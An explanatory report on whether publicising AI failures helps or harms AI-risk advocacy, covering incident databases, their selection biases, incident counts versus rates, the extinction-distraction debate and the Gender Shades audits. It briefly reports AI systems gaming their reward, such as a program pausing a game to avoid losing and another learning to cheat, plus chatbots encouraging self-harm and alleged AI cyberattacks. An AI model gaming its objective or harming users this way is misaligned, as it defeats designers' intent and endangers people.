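# Does publicising the failures of AI products help or harm the effort to reduce AI risk?

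## What does it mean to publicise AI failures, and what would count as a backfire?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes fail in ways that hurt people, as when a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions or a face-matching program leads police to arrest the wrong man. Publicising AI failures means collecting such cases and showing them to people who might act on them. It is a common tool of AI-risk advocacy, the public effort to persuade developers, governments or citizens to reduce harm from AI, whether present harm or future catastrophe. Supporters think concrete cases show what the problem is and push companies and legislators to deal with it. Critics reply that the practice can damage the reputation of a whole technology, produce poor rules, lead rivals to move faster or make the people giving the warnings less credible.

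One way to publicise AI failures is to compile a list of them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, co-wrote an early example. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists sixteen failures, from a 1959 "General Problem Solver" that could not solve real-world problems to a fatal self-driving car crash in 2016. It excludes hacking and other deliberate causes, and includes only the first instance of each kind of failure. Based on the list, the paper predicts that failures will become more frequent and more severe as AI becomes more capable. Ten of the sixteen entries date from 2015 and 2016, which fits the prediction but would also happen if journalists had begun to pay more attention.

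By 2020 several other people kept their own lists in shared documents and on code-hosting sites. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, thought these too hard to search and introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID). He modelled it on aviation accident records and the numbered catalogue of software flaws that security engineers share. An incident database is a public, searchable collection of AI incidents, which its editors draw mostly from press reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names the AIID and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) as the two most prominent that are still maintained. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated collection called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

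Audits that name companies run the same test on several firms' products and publish each firm's score. In one audit, listed by the OECD monitor in November 2026, the firm Podqi reported that Perplexity sent shoppers to fake or risky websites in 15% of cases, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Campaigns use one or a few cases to support a demand. In a San Francisco lawsuit summarised by the same monitor, a coalition of advocacy groups cites documented cyberattacks by AI systems and asks for a halt to further model development at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies.

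### From press report to numbered entry

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The AIID's working definition adds the word "alleged". Its editors record public allegations and do not rule on each one (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

A minor crash in Japan shows how an entry comes about. On 9 November 2026 a driverless bus began a passenger trial in the city of Toyooka, swerved to avoid an oncoming large vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt, and the city published a notice suspending the service. Under the guide, a submitter first enters a source such as this notice as a "report", with its address, title, author, date and full text. An editor then checks four things:

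- whether the source describes a specific event;
- whether it identifies an AI system;
- whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without that system;
- whether the harm, or near harm, goes beyond ordinary inconvenience.

The editor also searches the existing records, because a second article about the same crash, or a lawsuit over it, is added as another report under the existing number. A new event gets its own number, a cautiously worded title, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the developer, the deployer and whoever was harmed. The bus case is Incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database.

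The guide counts it as a near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. The guide usually doesn't count a case where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. It also normally excludes a wrong chatbot answer that no one relies on. Editors file a danger that has not yet led to an event as an "issue"; the OECD calls this a "hazard".

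Even a careful editor often cannot determine whether an AI system caused a harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that saying a system caused a harm means saying the harm would not have occurred without it, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Outsiders rarely see the technical details, and the company may not have kept adequate logs. Paeth and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting would still leave gaps, and that editors should record their uncertainty and carry on, as their counterparts in aviation and computer security do.

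In mid-November 2026 the highest incident number on the AIID's front page was 1828. Editors retire duplicate numbers, so the true total is probably somewhat lower. Paeth and colleagues had counted just over 750 incidents in 2024. Incidents have since been added faster: *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 incident numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). Atherton warned against reading such figures as a rate of harm. At least fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, because he had gone back through the local press there.

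The figures for AIAAIC are older. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more reports. The OECD monitor showed about 19,000 entries in November 2026, roughly ten times the AIID's figure. Much of the gap is probably due to method, since the monitor uses software to label news stories and counts hazards as well as incidents. That month's hazards included a German start-up's $30 million funding round for drone software and a speech in which a Federal Reserve governor warned about jobs. The AIID presumably wouldn't count either as an incident, because its guide excludes forecasts and general concerns. So a campaigner who speaks of "nineteen thousand AI incidents" is including some stories in which nothing has yet gone wrong.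 Growth in coverage also isn't necessarily evidence of growing danger. According to the monitor's front page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

### What the advocates want

People who draw on these collections want different things. Some want redress for present harm, such as compensation, a corrected record or an apology. Abercrombie and colleagues wrote partly for them, hoping to help citizens and campaigning organisations report violations. Others want safer products. McGregor imagined a product manager who, before designing a recommendation system for children, looks up what went wrong with earlier ones. He added that a shareable entry helps that manager argue with colleagues who are in a hurry. The groups suing in San Francisco want development to stop, or at least to slow.

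A further aim is to prevent catastrophe. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on "AI existential safety", defines that field as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. People with this aim are particularly interested in small failures. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argued that one failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, might leave no chance of recovery. If so, any lessons must come from smaller failures. This is why some people hope for a warning shot, an AI failure serious enough to alarm people but small enough to leave time to respond.

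Publicity often serves these aims together, but it can advance one while setting back another, so whether it "worked" depends on the aim. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot gives children dangerous advice, and the company fixes the fault within a week. This is a success for anyone who wanted a safer product, but it may be a setback for someone who wanted development to slow down, because the public has one less reason to object and the company has a better product to sell. Or suppose that, after a run of bad press, a developer withdraws its most capable model from sale but keeps using it internally. Customers are safer, but outsiders can no longer observe the system that most worries advocates concerned about catastrophe.

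### From failure to response

A failure produces any of these results only if it is publicised, an audience hears of it, and that audience responds. Many failures never become public. Abercrombie and colleagues note that without legal duties to report, companies have little incentive to admit harms that could expose them to lawsuits or damage their reputation. Failures that do become public may be reported in several steps. A local news story becomes an AIID report, and the tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) then uses language models to classify such reports for policymakers and researchers. Each step involves selection and simplification. The selection is a form of problem-setting, which means deciding what the problem is before choosing a solution, and it limits which solutions are considered. A list weighted towards failures the press notices can therefore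 bias every later decision.

The effect of publicising a failure depends on the audience as well as the message. A developer who reads about a failure may correct the product. Legislators may regulate, most readily after a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. Gradual harms can also have political consequences. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. The scandal brought down the government, although Paeth and colleagues could find no clear start or end date for it.

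Customers and voters may respond with stigma, a mark of danger or disgrace that makes people shun a whole class of things regardless of each one's merits. When a technology is stigmatised, people give up its safe uses along with its dangerous ones. Some advocates would accept that loss and favour pre-emptive stigmatisation, which means attaching stigma to a technology before it is widely used or has done the feared harm.

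Two further responses work against most of the aims above. First, rivals may race. Competitors and foreign governments can learn from a story about an AI system, even a story of harm, what such systems can now do, and a warning about it can slide into arms-race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one side must win. Second, the audience may come to distrust the messenger, because the case turned out to be exaggerated or because earlier alarms came to nothing. One story can set off several of these responses at once in different audiences, so publicity should be judged by its net effect.

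### Backfire, measured against silence

Advocacy backfires when it leaves its goal further away than silence would have. A campaign has not backfired if it achieves nothing, or if it does a little good with money that might have been better spent elsewhere. An angry reaction from industry does not prove a backfire either, since companies may complain loudly about a rule that makes their products safer.

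Whether a campaign to publicise AI failures backfires depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose advocates publicise a fatal accident and a parliament then passes a weak law. If parliament would otherwise have passed nothing, the advocates have gained something. But the campaign backfired if a stronger bill was already on its way and the uproar led ministers to rush out the weak law instead.

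Nobody can observe that alternative, so a claim of backfire is hard to establish for the same reason as an editor's judgement that an AI system caused a harm. Failures also usually get some publicity even when advocates stay silent, because journalists, courts and companies publicise them too. Toyooka suspended its bus and announced the crash itself, and the AIID's entry could not have influenced that decision. The guide provides for recording such "incident responses", but it defines them as actions that someone took because of the incident, which leaves open whether publicity contributed.

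Comparing publicised failures with unpublicised ones is also unreliable. Advocates choose the most serious and clearest cases, which would have drawn a stronger response anyway, and failures that stayed secret are missing from the data. The effects also appear at different speeds. A company can patch a product in days, but a stigma may take years to form and longer to fade, so early assessments will tend to make a publicity campaign look better than it is. An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to read a story about a failure or no story, but it measures what readers say they think, not what a legislature or laboratory does.

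### Pressure from outside and motives within

The effect of publicising failures depends a good deal on how developers react to pressure. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, distinguishes two kinds of measures for making AI safer. Extrinsic measures, such as regulation, impose constraints or incentives on developers, who may comply without caring about the purpose. Intrinsic measures make developers want to build safe designs, for example through professional norms or messages from people they respect. Baum thought that earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic ones were at least as important.

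Publicity can be an extrinsic or an intrinsic measure. A report that threatens a company's sales is an extrinsic incentive, while one that makes engineers ashamed of a careless design affects their own motives. Baum lists stigma among the intrinsic measures, provided that it attaches to AI that is not beneficial. A stigma on all AI would give a careful engineer no reason to stay careful, since it would apply to her work too.

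Baum also argues that the two kinds interact, because how developers react to a constraint can determine whether it succeeds. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their animals work with hardly any enforcement because people accept them. A measure that people resent may do worse than no measure at all. His example is the belief that an American constitutional ban on flag burning would lead more people to burn flags in protest. No such ban exists, so the example is conjecture, and Baum drew his cases from other fields because there was little research on AI developers.

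There is some experimental evidence that outside pressure can weaken people's own motivation, an effect psychologists call crowding out. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports a test on 513 American adults who were hesitant about vaccination. One in seven said they would take a COVID-19 vaccine without an incentive but declined when asked to consider a payment, and the prompt also lowered participants' belief that the vaccine was safe by nine percentage points. Other experiments with payment have found no loss of motivation. Evidence about paying patients is also weak evidence about how engineers respond to bad press. A patient may take an offer of money as a sign that the vaccine is risky, whereas an engineer who reads about a failure learns of a risk that already existed. For crowding out to happen in AI, engineers who would have fixed or reported a fault unprompted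 would have to stop because they had come to see safety as their critics' cause.

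## How does a list of past failures shape the problem people try to solve?

The idea of problem-setting comes largely from Donald Schön of MIT. His essay *Generative metaphor* (Schön, 1993; first published in 1979) argues that people often define a social problem without noticing, through the metaphor they use to describe it. One of his examples, which the firm Pocketbook retells on its blog, is the neighbourhood that planners call a "blight". Blight is a disease, so the word suggests treating the area or cutting it out. If officials described the same streets as a settled community whose residents are short of money, they would look at wages, rents and repairs, and demolition would seem strange.

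AI incident databases have a metaphor of this kind too. The AIID's comes from aviation, where an accident is a single event that investigators can explain and engineers can prevent from happening again. The metaphor suits a bus that hits a wall better than a welfare algorithm that wrongs families for years. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report, classify and investigate. AIAAIC, for instance, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". This definition tends to exclude harms that build up slowly or that companies conceal, even before an editor reads any reports.

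### One arrest, several problems

Even when an incident gets onto a list, people can disagree about what kind of problem it is. In Detroit, police use of facial recognition led to three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. One campaigner might say the software is defective because it picks out the wrong face too often, so the vendor should improve it or withdraw it. Another might say the firm was negligent in selling it without proper tests or warnings, and that a court should make it pay. A third might blame the police for treating a computer match as proof, and for doing so most often in places they already watch closely. On that view, a more accurate program could make things worse, because officers would trust it more. A fourth might say that nobody can limit the use of such a technology once the police have it, and ask for a ban.

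*From Incidents to Insights* reports that Detroit responded by adding safeguards to how its police use facial recognition, while defending the technology's benefits. So the city accepted a mild version of the third description and rejected the fourth.

The difference between a defective product and a negligent firm matters in court. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) explains that a negligence claim concerns the defendant's conduct, starting with whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. American law also allows claims for injuries caused by a product that is defective or unreasonably dangerous in normal or foreseeable use. But lawyers disagree about whether software is a product or a service, so an advocate who writes "defective product" in a press release is taking a side in that dispute, perhaps unintentionally.

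Companies have good reason to dispute these descriptions. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a company spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. If that is right, the hospital is partly responsible for the failure.

One incident can contain all of these problems at once. *From Incidents to Insights* describes Macrae's 2022 analysis of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae found twenty-four sources of risk, some technical and others organisational, structural or cultural. This was possible because regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings, which they haven't done for most incidents in the AIID. An ordinary entry has a short description and some press articles, so readers will tend to define the problem as the journalist did.

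### A test in the classroom

One small study looked at whether browsing an incident database changes what people think the problem is. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes an 80-minute session at the start of a graduate course on AI and society. Each student looked through ten incidents from the database, chose one that caught their attention, and noted who was responsible, who had suffered and how anyone had dealt with it. Teams of four then searched for a recent incident that the database lacked and submitted a report. Students named the value they thought most urgent for the responsible use of machine learning, before the session and again in the three days after it.

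Thirty-six students took part, and thirty answered both times. The number who put safety first rose from 9 to 12, and the number who chose accountability rose from 3 to 6. Fewer chose fairness (down from 9 to 6) and transparency (down from 6 to 3). Eighteen students gave the same answer twice.

Feffer and colleagues suspect that the contents of the database caused the shift. Many entries were about malfunctions such as self-driving car crashes, and in most cases nobody responsible had faced serious consequences. One student wrote, "It struck me how few incidents had been truly resolved". Of the 31 incidents the students picked, 16 concerned safety and only 8 concerned fairness, which fits this explanation.

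This is weak evidence, though. The change could easily have been due to chance (the two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.34), there was no control group, and two of the three researchers were teaching the course. The students had also talked to one another, which might have changed their views even without the database. Prior knowledge may matter too. Five of the ten students with some earlier training in AI ethics chose accountability afterwards, compared with one of the other twenty.

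Two-thirds of the students said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. But it didn't give them a better idea of what engineers should do. A list of failures may be better at creating urgency than at suggesting a remedy, and a campaigner who relies on one would have to supply the remedy separately.

### Which failures reach the list

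If the mix of incidents influences readers, it matters how that mix comes about. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote, describes six filters between a harm and an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was behind it, and make a record that survives. That record must reach a person willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half the harms that reached it, one in 64 would end up in the database.

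Some harms become public far more easily than others. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking output spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. In contrast, they imagine a credit-scoring model that marks down everyone in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single borrower can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

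The databases also seem to be skewed by geography. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC were in the United States, 6.5% in the United Kingdom and 5.9% in China. China's share of the world's AI use is surely higher, so the figure probably reflects where English-speaking journalists and volunteers look. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, likewise warns that the databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

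Individual volunteers also influence the list. *From Incidents to Insights* found seven AIID incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suggested that this might be because a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. One prolific contributor admitted to looking for more articles about an incident until the articles stopped being interesting or time ran out.

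Slow harms are probably the largest gap in the records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. The paper says the records probably under-count harms such as a growing dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce a reportable event. The records also contain no child's own account, since everything in them comes through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform.

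Someone who took such a list as representative of AI harm would conclude that the harm is mostly sudden and mostly American, and that famous companies cause much of it. Product recalls, lawsuits and rules for the biggest developers would then seem the obvious remedies. These might work well for the failures on the list, but they would do little for a borrower penalised for their postcode.

### Counts and rates

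A list of failures also doesn't show how often people used the systems without trouble, so it can't be used alone to work out the failure rate. If recorded incidents rose from 100 to 200 a year while uses of AI rose from 1 billion to 4 billion, the number of incidents would double but the rate would halve, from one per 10 million uses to one per 20 million. The number matters to a hospital treating the injured, which would have twice as many patients, while a customer deciding whether to use the product would care more about the rate.

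The same rise in recorded incidents is compatible with AI having become much safer per use or much more dangerous, depending on how the share of incidents recorded has changed. Suppose a database received 100 entries one year and 200 the next, while AI use quadrupled. If it recorded one incident in ten in the first year, there were really 1,000 incidents. If it recorded one in five the next year, there were still 1,000, and the rate per use fell by three-quarters. If it recorded only one in forty, there were 8,000, and the rate doubled.

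Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations therefore rose by about two thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to about a third.

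Incident counts would have given a very different impression. Between the same two years, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in the OECD monitor, though many of the 77 were duplicates or general warnings. A campaigner could have used these figures to claim a sixfold or nearly tenfold rise.

The estimates are rough because they rest on percentages that OpenAI published about its own products and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave similarly, which is doubtful for the "companion" characters popular with teenagers. Allowing for error, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% chance that use rose while harm per use fell, and about a 10% chance that harm per use rose. In the remaining cases, the data did not support a classification.

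They argue that comparing one year with the next is safer than trusting either year's total, because a constant bias cancels out. But press interest may change. It can inflate incident counts while AI is news, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, warns that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

### From past failures to future ones

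The lack of a denominator is a problem for Yampolskiy's prediction that failures will become more frequent and more severe as AI becomes more capable. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generalise from their timeline that an AI built for a task will sooner or later fail at it. They infer, for example, that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not, and that a robot on Mars will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater. A general AI, able to do everything that today's specialised systems do, would, they argue, fail in all the same ways, in new ways that arise from combinations, and perhaps in ways with no precedent. Since such a system could affect everything, one of its mistakes might threaten human existence.

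*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, makes more modest use of the historical record. It sorts past failures into types so that developers can assess risks early and choose a response quickly when a similar failure occurs.

The generalisation is easy to accept because it is so weak. A system that fails once in a billion uses confirms it as well as one that fails every day. The claim about frequency is more specific, and the self-harm estimates are a counterexample to it, at least per use. By those estimates, ChatGPT's share of undesired responses in conversations about self-harm fell from about 60% in early 2024 to about 8% at the end of 2025, as OpenAI introduced newer models and better safeguards. Total failures can still grow if use grows faster than the failure rate falls, but the cause is then wider use, not greater capability.

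Product errors, however numerous, are also poor evidence about loss of control. The 2016 timeline includes a voice assistant that was told "call me an ambulance" and began to address its user as Ambulance. A more capable assistant makes fewer mistakes like this. People who worry about losing control of AI fear nearly the opposite failure, in which a system is very good at pursuing something its makers didn't want.

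Some of the paper's other examples are more relevant. One program learned to touch a football repeatedly because it received credit for possession. Another paused a game to avoid losing, and a program written in 1982 to make discoveries learned to cheat. These systems scored well on the measure their designers had set but did poorly at what the designers intended, and greater skill could plausibly widen that gap. The cyberattacks cited in the San Francisco lawsuit may belong in this group, depending on whether anyone had told the systems to attack. An advocate concerned about loss of control would do better with a dozen cases like these than with a thousand assorted product faults.

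A long list of past failures might mislead readers about catastrophe. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so its absence from the list is no evidence that it can't happen. Yet someone who reads hundreds of cases in which something broke, the company apologised and life went on could easily come to expect the next failure to go the same way. This is a conjecture about readers, but it gives advocates a reason to say explicitly which failures people could not recover from.

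Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that computer security aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas the safety of a superintelligent system would require that none succeed, a standard they think nobody can meet. They also reject, for such a system, the usual practice of releasing almost-finished software to volunteers who report faults. The comparison with aviation fits badly here because investigators study a crash to make the next aircraft safer, which assumes that the first crash did limited damage.

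### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harm?

Some people who work on present harms think that talk of extinction directs people to the wrong problem. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics argue that speculation about future systems draws attention away from documented harms such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. They also argue that this suits technology companies, which would presumably prefer a debate about hypothetical machines to one about products they already sell.

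*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar complaint from Britain's House of Lords, which called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The paper also argues that neither side of the debate adequately describes the harms facing the global South.

On the other side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* holds that people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) questions the division between present harms and existential risk, because present harms may also magnify threats to humanity's survival. If so, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk. *Big bang, low bar* rejects the *Nature* editorial's dismissal of existential risk because, as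 its title suggests, a possible harm can be large enough to deserve attention even if it is unlikely.

The effect depends largely on whether people have a fixed amount of concern, so that more for one danger leaves less for another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with opening paragraphs about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

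The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both experiments that used this scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose slightly. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

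One result went against the paper's conclusion. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). There was no drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants and was partly meant to check such results. The earlier result was most likely a fluke, though a small effect on this one measure remains possible.

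The experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction charge, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited time and money. A survey participant can rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction has a month less for benefit fraud algorithms, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

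The article also analyses only how headlines about extinction affect concern about present harms. Advocates who publicise present failures in the hope of preventing a catastrophe need to know whether repeated stories about chatbots and car crashes make people more worried about losing control of AI or leave them thinking that chatbots and car crashes are the whole problem. Some advocates hope to gain public support by focusing on present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), for example, tested messages on 1,063 people and, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend messages about present harms over those about extinction. But someone who supports action on AI because of job losses or mental health may want quite different action from someone who fears extinction.

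## Do developers correct their products when failures become public?

The most direct benefit an advocate can hope for from publicising a failure is that the company fixes its product. The clearest evidence that companies do this comes from face-analysis software, an older kind of AI. Researchers tested several programs in 2017, criticised them by name in early 2018 and tested them again that summer.

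### The audit that named three companies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Two existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of light-skinned faces (80% and 86%), so a program could do well on them while failing on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and labelled each by sex and by skin type, on a scale that dermatologists use.

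Each of the three programs classified between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly overall, but IBM's misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and only 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but at least 61% of each program's errors. Poor photographs from some countries can't fully explain this, because the pattern was much the same in the South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality.

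The researchers published their findings in stages, much as security experts do with software flaws. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the results that named none of them. The *New York Times* reported the study on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three. IBM released a new version of its program 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about 190 days.

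Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits. They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and a small face-recognition firm called Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each program misclassified in the second test, for the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
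|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |

The three named companies did not make their programs fairer by making them worse for everyone else. In 2017 their error rates ranged from 0.7% (Face++) to 12% (IBM) for darker-skinned men, and from 1.7% (Microsoft) to 7.1% (IBM) for lighter-skinned women. By 2018 they had cut their errors by up to 5 percentage points for men as a whole and by up to 4 for lighter-skinned people as a whole.

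IBM ran a version of the test itself and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Without the second audit, readers would have had only IBM's own figures to judge how much its program had improved.

### Two companies without a first score

Amazon and Kairos do not show what the other three companies would have done if nobody had named them. Nobody had tested either company's program in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge. Amazon's program might have misclassified half of darker-skinned women in 2017, in which case it improved by almost 19 points by the following summer, slightly more than IBM's did. It might also have misclassified 31% of them, in which case it did not improve at all.

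The two added companies were also unusual. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was promoting its program to police forces, and Kairos because it had already engaged publicly with the first audit. Kairos therefore knew of the publicity and may have acted on it. If so, the comparison would understate the effect of publicity. With only five companies, one firm's release plans could also change the overall result.

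Other evidence also suggests that the audit made a difference. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The biggest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, although this is weaker evidence than it looks because the programs already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men and had little room to improve. Microsoft and Face++ cut their errors on darker-skinned women by around nine-tenths in fifteen months. The timing could be a coincidence, but it is more likely that the audit led the companies to do at least some of the work sooner.

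It is harder to say how much of this was due to publicity. IBM released its new version about two weeks after the first newspaper story, so it almost certainly began work while the findings were still private, though it knew the researchers intended to publish. The study therefore tested a combination of a private warning, a deadline and a public comparison with rivals, and it can't separate their effects. An advocate who goes to the press without a private warning is doing something different from what Buolamwini and Gebru did.

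Raji and Buolamwini think the comparison with rivals was important because once one named company released a better program, the others risked losing customers and attracting more criticism. They contrast this with audits that keep companies anonymous, which put no particular firm under pressure, and audits of a single firm, which give it no competitor to catch up with. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited Amazon's product alone, the company defended the technology and argued that life would be worse if society outlawed inventions because some people might abuse them. This fits Raji and Buolamwini's account, but it is only one case, and Amazon may just have been more stubborn than the other companies.

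### What the new versions left unrepaired

The companies repaired the narrow fault that the audit had measured, which was errors in guessing a person's sex. Face recognition leads to wrongful arrests when it makes mistakes in a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition programs, covering most of the industry, on that task. They produced false matches for African-American and Asian faces between 10 and 100 times as often as for white faces, depending on the program. This doesn't mean that the earlier repairs had failed, since the task was different, but the improved audit scores were not good evidence that face recognition in general had become fair.

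A company might also learn to pass the test without improving much elsewhere. The auditors withheld their labelled photographs from the companies between the two tests, which made this harder. But the portraits came from public websites and the paper explained how to rebuild the collection, so a company could have tuned its program to similar portraits. Official portraits, with even lighting and people looking at the camera, are also much easier to classify than ordinary photographs or security camera footage.

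One repair created a new problem. The companies said the remedy was largely more varied training data, and IBM assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces to provide it. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to help train face-analysis software. A campaigner for equal accuracy would have welcomed the collection, but one worried about surveillance could reasonably have thought the audit had made things worse.

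In the months after the audit, Microsoft also set up an internal committee on AI and ethics, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency. These steps could in principle affect many products. But they are easy to announce, and nobody has measured their effect on error rates in the way that the second audit measured the new programs.

### The withdrawal from police sales

In June 2020, three of the audited companies went further. IBM left the face-recognition market and shut down its service. Amazon said it would stop police from using its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until the United States had a federal law on the technology. For people who objected to police use of face recognition regardless of its accuracy, these decisions mattered more than all the improvements of 2018.

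The audit only partly explains the companies' decisions. They acted more than two years after its publication, during large protests over racial equality. Until then they had responded to criticism by improving or defending their programs while continuing to sell them. But the protests were not about software, and the companies might not have thought of face recognition if campaigners had not spent two years connecting it with race. Shareholders had used *Gender Shades* in an ACLU letter urging Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies. The audit probably gave critics their evidence, and the protests made those critics harder for companies to ignore.

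The three promises differed in strength. To break its promise, IBM would have had to re-enter a market it had left. Amazon had committed to only a year, and Microsoft had tied its decision to a law that Congress might never pass. None of the promises bound other suppliers. In Detroit, for example, the police kept using facial recognition after the false arrests there, though with extra safeguards.

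### How often companies respond at all

Face-analysis programs are convenient to audit because anyone can pay to use them and run the same photographs through them twice, but after most AI failures, outsiders can see only what the company says. In 2023, the AI Incident Database began tagging press reports that contain an official public response from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system. To qualify, the response must at least acknowledge the incident directly and without prompting. The editors hoped that companies would also explain what had gone wrong, so that other developers could avoid the same mistake.

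*From Incidents to Insights* examined how this had worked by March 2025, when the database held 962 incidents. Editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. The researchers read them all and found that only five met the database's own definition of a response. Many of the others recorded reactions from victims, parents or legislators. In the rest, a company had commented only because a journalist or regulator asked, and it often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher blamed the supplier, which had assured it that humans wrote the articles.

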